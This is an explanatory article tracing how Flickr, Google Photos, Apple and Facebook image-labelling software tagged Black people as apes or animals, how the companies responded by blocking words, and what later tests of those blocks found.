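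The list gives the words for which the researchers wanted to train classifiers, so it does not prove that visitors to Flickr saw any of these tags in 2016. Flickr could have trained an "ape" classifier and kept it switched off, and "fat" may appear only because somebody printed an earlier version of the list. Even so, the list points to a weakness of label removal. The researchers chose a new vocabulary from what users typed, and many people type "ape" when they tag zoo photos. Removed words will return unless someone keeps a record of them and checks each new vocabulary against it.

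### Auto-tags under Flickr's present owner

SmugMug, a photo-hosting company, bought Flickr in 2018 (Weinstein, *Flickr*, 2026). Around the time of the sale, RBA reported that Flickr was still adding auto-tags without asking for confirmation. Three years after Flickr had promised constant improvement, Blakeman found some of the tags helpful but thought the error rate "far too high".

As of August 2026, Flickr's help page on tagging does not mention auto-tags. It explains how members can add and remove tags and decide who else may add them. Members can now also delete a tag from all their photos at once, which would have saved a lot of work in May 2015 if it had applied to the software's tags. SmugMug may have stopped the auto-tagging, or it may only have hidden the software's tags again while still using them for search, as Flickr did before May 2015.

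## Did the episode foreshadow Google Photos' "gorillas" label?

Google launched a photo service eight days after newspapers reported Flickr's "ape" tag. A month later its software labelled photos of two Black people "Gorillas", and Google stopped this by deleting the word, as Flickr had probably done with "ape". The cases are very similar, but there is no evidence that anyone working on Google Photos knew about Flickr's mistake, though they did know that their own software had labelled people as animals before.

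### The night of 28 June

Google Photos opened on 28 May 2015. In *Picture this*, its head, Sabharwal (2015), told users they didn't have to tag or label anything because the service would organise their pictures by "the people, places, and things that matter". Flickr had launched its visible auto-tags three weeks earlier for much the same reason. But Flickr's tags appeared on public pages, while only the owner of the photos could see Google's groups.

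Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old web developer, was half-watching the BET awards on Sunday 28 June when a friend's selfie came up in Google Photos, according to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015). He scrolled through his pictures and saw that the software had correctly identified his brother's graduation. Then he found a series of photos of himself and a friend at a concert under the label "Gorillas". He tweeted a screenshot in which the other groups, such as "airplanes", "bikes" and "cars", looked right. USA Today's *Google Photos labeled black people 'gorillas'* (2015) reprinted a tweet in which he wrote that only his photos with this friend had the problem.

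Yonatan Zunger, the chief architect of Google's social network, Google+, replied about two hours later, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. He asked for permission to examine the data in Alciné's account. Techpoint Africa's *Google’s Photo App Accidentally Tagged Blacks As Gorillas* says he answered within an hour, but the two tweets it links to were posted an hour and 45 minutes apart, according to the timestamps encoded in their ID numbers.

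A couple of hours later Zunger wrote that a fix was on its way, but it didn't fully work. Alciné found that two photos still came up in searches for both "gorilla" and "gorillas", according to tweets in Business Insider's *A major flaw in Google's algorithm allegedly tagged two black people's faces*. On Monday Zunger said that Google would stop using the label altogether but was still clearing up the search results, according to FOX61's *Google rushes to fix software that tagged African Americans as gorillas* (2015). WNYC says Google resolved the matter within 14 hours, which is probably about right for the label but too early for the search results.

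Google also promised two longer-term fixes, better recognition of dark-skinned faces and work on what Zunger called "words to be careful about in photos of people", in a tweet quoted in PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023). The second sounds like a rule for withholding certain words whenever a photo shows a person. Flickr could have used such a rule too.

| | Flickr | Google Photos |
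|---|---|---|
| Launch | 7 May 2015 (visible auto-tags) | 28 May 2015 |
| Days from launch to exposure | 9 or fewer for "sport" on Auschwitz photos (forum); 13 for "ape" (press) | 31 |
| Who found the error | Flickr users, then newspapers | Alciné, in his own photos |
| First known public response | Press statement by 20 May, at least four days after a user mentioned the Auschwitz tag | Tweet from a senior engineer in under two hours |
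| Wording | "issues with inaccurate auto-tags", with no apology in the main reports | "appalled and genuinely sorry that this happened" |
| Immediate fix | "Ape" gone by 20 May, probably through label removal | Label removal, after a first fix failed |

Google responded better than Flickr, though it had an easier start. Alciné's screenshot quickly reached an engineer who could act on it, while the Auschwitz complaint was in a thread of more than 2,000 replies. Flickr's wording is harder to excuse, because its statement didn't acknowledge that history made the error worse. Zunger also called Google's error "ordinary machine learning trouble", but he added that "the history of racism is what makes this error particularly bad".

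### Did Google have a warning?

Journalists connected the two cases at once. The Independent's *Google Photos tags black people as 'gorillas', puts pictures in special folder* (2015) called Google's problem "almost identical" to Flickr's, and Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* later wrote that Google's misstep "mirrored" it. Neither reports that anyone at Google had followed the Flickr story. Zunger does not mention Flickr in the tweets the press quoted, and no former Google employee appears to have said since whether the Photos team knew about Flickr's tags.

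Someone at Google probably read about Flickr's auto-tags, since Flickr was a rival and the tags were international news in the week before Google Photos launched. But there is no record of anyone at Google checking Google Photos for the same fault.

Flickr and Google could easily have made the same mistake independently, because both had trained software to label pictures by their visual patterns alone.

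If someone at Google did read the reports of 20 May, there was time to remove a label, though probably not to fix the model. The eight days before Google Photos launched would have been very little time to retrain a model and test it on enough faces. Removing a word took Google less than a day once it decided to, and it had 39 days between those reports and Alciné's tweet. But that person would have had to consider words beyond the one in the news, because Flickr's tag was "ape" and deleting only that word would have left "gorilla" in place.

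Ordinary testing might not have caught the error. African Americans made up 2% of Google's workforce, according to USA Today. If 50 testers had been a random sample of that workforce, there would have been a 36% chance that none of them was Black. Charles Pulliam-Moore, a Fusion reporter quoted by USA Today, argued that such mistakes would be rarer if technology companies hired more engineers of colour. He may well be right, partly because those engineers would be more likely to think of the word "gorilla" beforehand. But a few more testers could still have missed an error that affected only some of one man's photos. It would have been safer to run the software on a large collection of photos of Black people and search the results for a list of insulting words.

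Google's engineers had a better reason to run such a check than any report about Flickr, because their own software had already labeled people as animals. Zunger tweeted that it used to tag people of all races as dogs, "for similar reasons", according to FOX61. In another tweet, which Colorlines reprinted, he said that until recently the software "was confusing white faces with dogs and seals". The tweets differ on whose faces were affected. After seeing such errors, the engineers could easily have asked which animal label would be the worst. Zunger may have done so, since he described the "gorillas" label as "high on my list of bugs you *never* want to see happen", though that may have been just a manner of speaking.

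Flickr's case foreshadowed Google's in that it showed both the error and the likely remedy five weeks earlier. There is no evidence for the stronger claim that Google knew about Flickr's example and ignored it.

### Why Google's case became the famous one

Later writers tend to use Google's error as their example. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) mentions it alongside a Nikon camera that kept asking people from an Asian background whether someone had blinked. The Markup's *Investigations and Tools* also cites it, in a discussion of Google's search results for "Black girls". This is a little odd, because anyone could have come across the "ape" tag on William's portrait, whereas only Alciné would have seen the "Gorillas" group if he hadn't posted it.

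None of these writers explains the choice. Google's size must have helped, and so must Alciné's own account, which included a screenshot. Flickr's story was also less clear-cut, because the same tag had appeared on a white woman's photo.

The best-supported reason is that Google's remedy kept the story in the news. The Markup mentions the blocked results along with the original error, and Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS* is mostly about the block. Anyone with a picture of a gorilla could check whether the app would find it. Reporters did so in 2018 and 2023, and each time they had to retell Alciné's story to explain why it couldn't.

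### Tests of the blocked words

Wired published the first large test in January 2018. It uploaded 40,000 images containing animals to Google Photos and searched for the animals by name, according to New York Magazine's *Google Removed Gorillas From Search to Fix Racist Algorithm* (2018). The app was good at finding pandas and poodles, but it returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". It found baboons, gibbons and marmosets, as well as capuchin and colobus monkeys if the search left out the word "monkey".

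The software could evidently still recognise a capuchin, so Google had blocked particular words and left much of the recognition in place. A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had blocked "gorilla" since 2015. According to Đuđić Kalinin, in *There, I fixed it*, Google had added the other three words more recently.

Wired also tried searching for people. "Black man" and "black woman" brought up black-and-white photos of men and women, respectively, and "African American" brought up a grazing antelope. Google may have restricted these searches too, as Đuđić Kalinin concluded, or the software may have applied "black" to the photograph rather than the person.

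The New York Times repeated the exercise in May 2023 on a much smaller scale, with 44 images of people, animals and objects. Google Photos found the cats and kangaroos but no primates, according to PetaPixel. Two of the words that had worked five years earlier no longer did:

| Search in Google Photos | Wired, January 2018 | New York Times, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| gorilla | nothing | nothing |
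| chimpanzee | nothing | nothing |
| monkey | nothing | nothing |
| baboon | found | nothing |
| orangutan | found | nothing |

Google's explanation makes it unlikely that the missing results were ordinary failures to recognise an animal, which would otherwise be possible with so few pictures. A spokesman said the company prevented the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". In effect, Google had decided that no threshold was high enough. In 2018, New York Magazine had offered a less flattering but compatible explanation, that a proper repair might not be worth the time and money to Google.

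Neither test could show whether Google's model still confused Black people with gorillas, because the block would have hidden the error. The tests established only that Google didn't trust the model enough to remove the block.

Apple's photo app had the same gap without any comparable scandal. In the New York Times test, it found particular animals but not most primates, and a search for "gorilla" found only pictures containing the written word, such as one of Gorilla Tape. Apple declined to comment. The gap was probably more than three and a half years old by then. *Suggested Searches in Apple Photos* (2019) recounts how a blogger who had photos of gorillas searched for the word on an iPhone and got no results. Other common words had also failed for the blogger, so that search alone doesn't prove that Apple blocked the word, but together with the later test it makes a block likely.

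### Mistakes that the blocks did not stop

Blocking the names of apes doesn't prevent offensive use of broader labels such as "Animal". Kayser-Bril's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* describes a Berlin lawyer whose iPhone had put pictures of Black people under that label. AlgorithmWatch, which published the article, took one of these pictures, a drawing, and made a second version with lighter-skinned characters. Apple's software labelled both versions "People", but only the darker one "Animals". Google Vision, a separate image-labelling service, added "Mammals" only to the darker version. Darkening the skin alone changed the label from a human to an animal in most of the other cartoons that AlgorithmWatch tried on Google Vision.

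This small test used drawings and gave no counts, and a white colleague's children had also turned up under "Animal" on Apple's software. But the pictures in each pair differed only in skin tone, so the test isolated the effect of colour, which the two Flickr photos could not do. William's portrait had been tagged "animal" too.

The same article describes a different remedy for a 2020 error, in which Google Vision labelled a thermometer "gun" when a dark-skinned hand held it and "tool" when the hand had a light-coloured overlay. Google kept the "gun" label but raised the threshold, so that it appears only when the software is highly certain. Google presumably kept the label because finding guns in pictures is more useful to people than finding gorillas.

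Facebook made a similar mistake with a video. On 27 June 2020 the Daily Mail uploaded footage of a white man's encounter with a group of Black men, and Facebook's software showed viewers a prompt asking whether they wanted to "keep seeing videos about Primates". A former Facebook employee, Darci Groves, drew attention to the prompt, according to Newser's *Video of Black Men Labeled 'Primates' on Facebook* (2021). The New York Times reported the incident in September 2021.

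Facebook apologised for an "unacceptable error" and went further than Flickr or Google had. WNYC's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021) reports that it switched off the whole topic recommendation feature while it looked for the cause. Facebook could do so because people can watch videos without such prompts, whereas a photo service that turned off all its labels would lose most of its search. Flickr's example may have done little for Google, but Google's much more famous mistake, six years old by 2021, did not prevent Facebook's either.

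### Photo search in 2025 and 2026

Both companies have since rebuilt their photo search around newer models. In 2024 Google announced Ask Photos, which lets people search their pictures by asking questions in ordinary language. The rollout resumed in June 2025 after a pause, according to PetaPixel's *Google Resumes Rollout of AI-Based ‘Ask Photos’ Image Search* (2025). Google said it was adding its classic search to Ask Photos because users wanted faster results for simple words like "dogs". Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models, handles the complicated questions. Many users still preferred the old search, and in March 2026 Google announced a toggle between the two, as ARY News' *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* reports.

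MacRumors reports that users have been able to search Apple's app with descriptions such as "kids laughing at swings" since iOS 18. Apple announced in June 2026 that it had also rebuilt the search index, according to MacRumors' *Apple Rebuilds Search Infrastructure Across Platforms* (2026).

Nobody appears to have published a test of primate searches in either app since May 2023, so it is unknown whether Google Photos can find gorillas as of December 2026. Museum of Failure says Google's block was still in place "nearly a decade later", but its page is undated and doesn't describe a test.

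Searching by sentence also makes it easier to get around a block on words. Someone who types "the huge hairy animal behind the glass at the zoo" uses none of the words that Google blocked in 2018. To stop every such search, Google would have to control what Gemini returns, not just block words. A new test would need to try whole sentences as well as single words, with Ask Photos on and off. It would also need photos of Black people, because a search that finds gorillas again would show only that Google had lifted the block.
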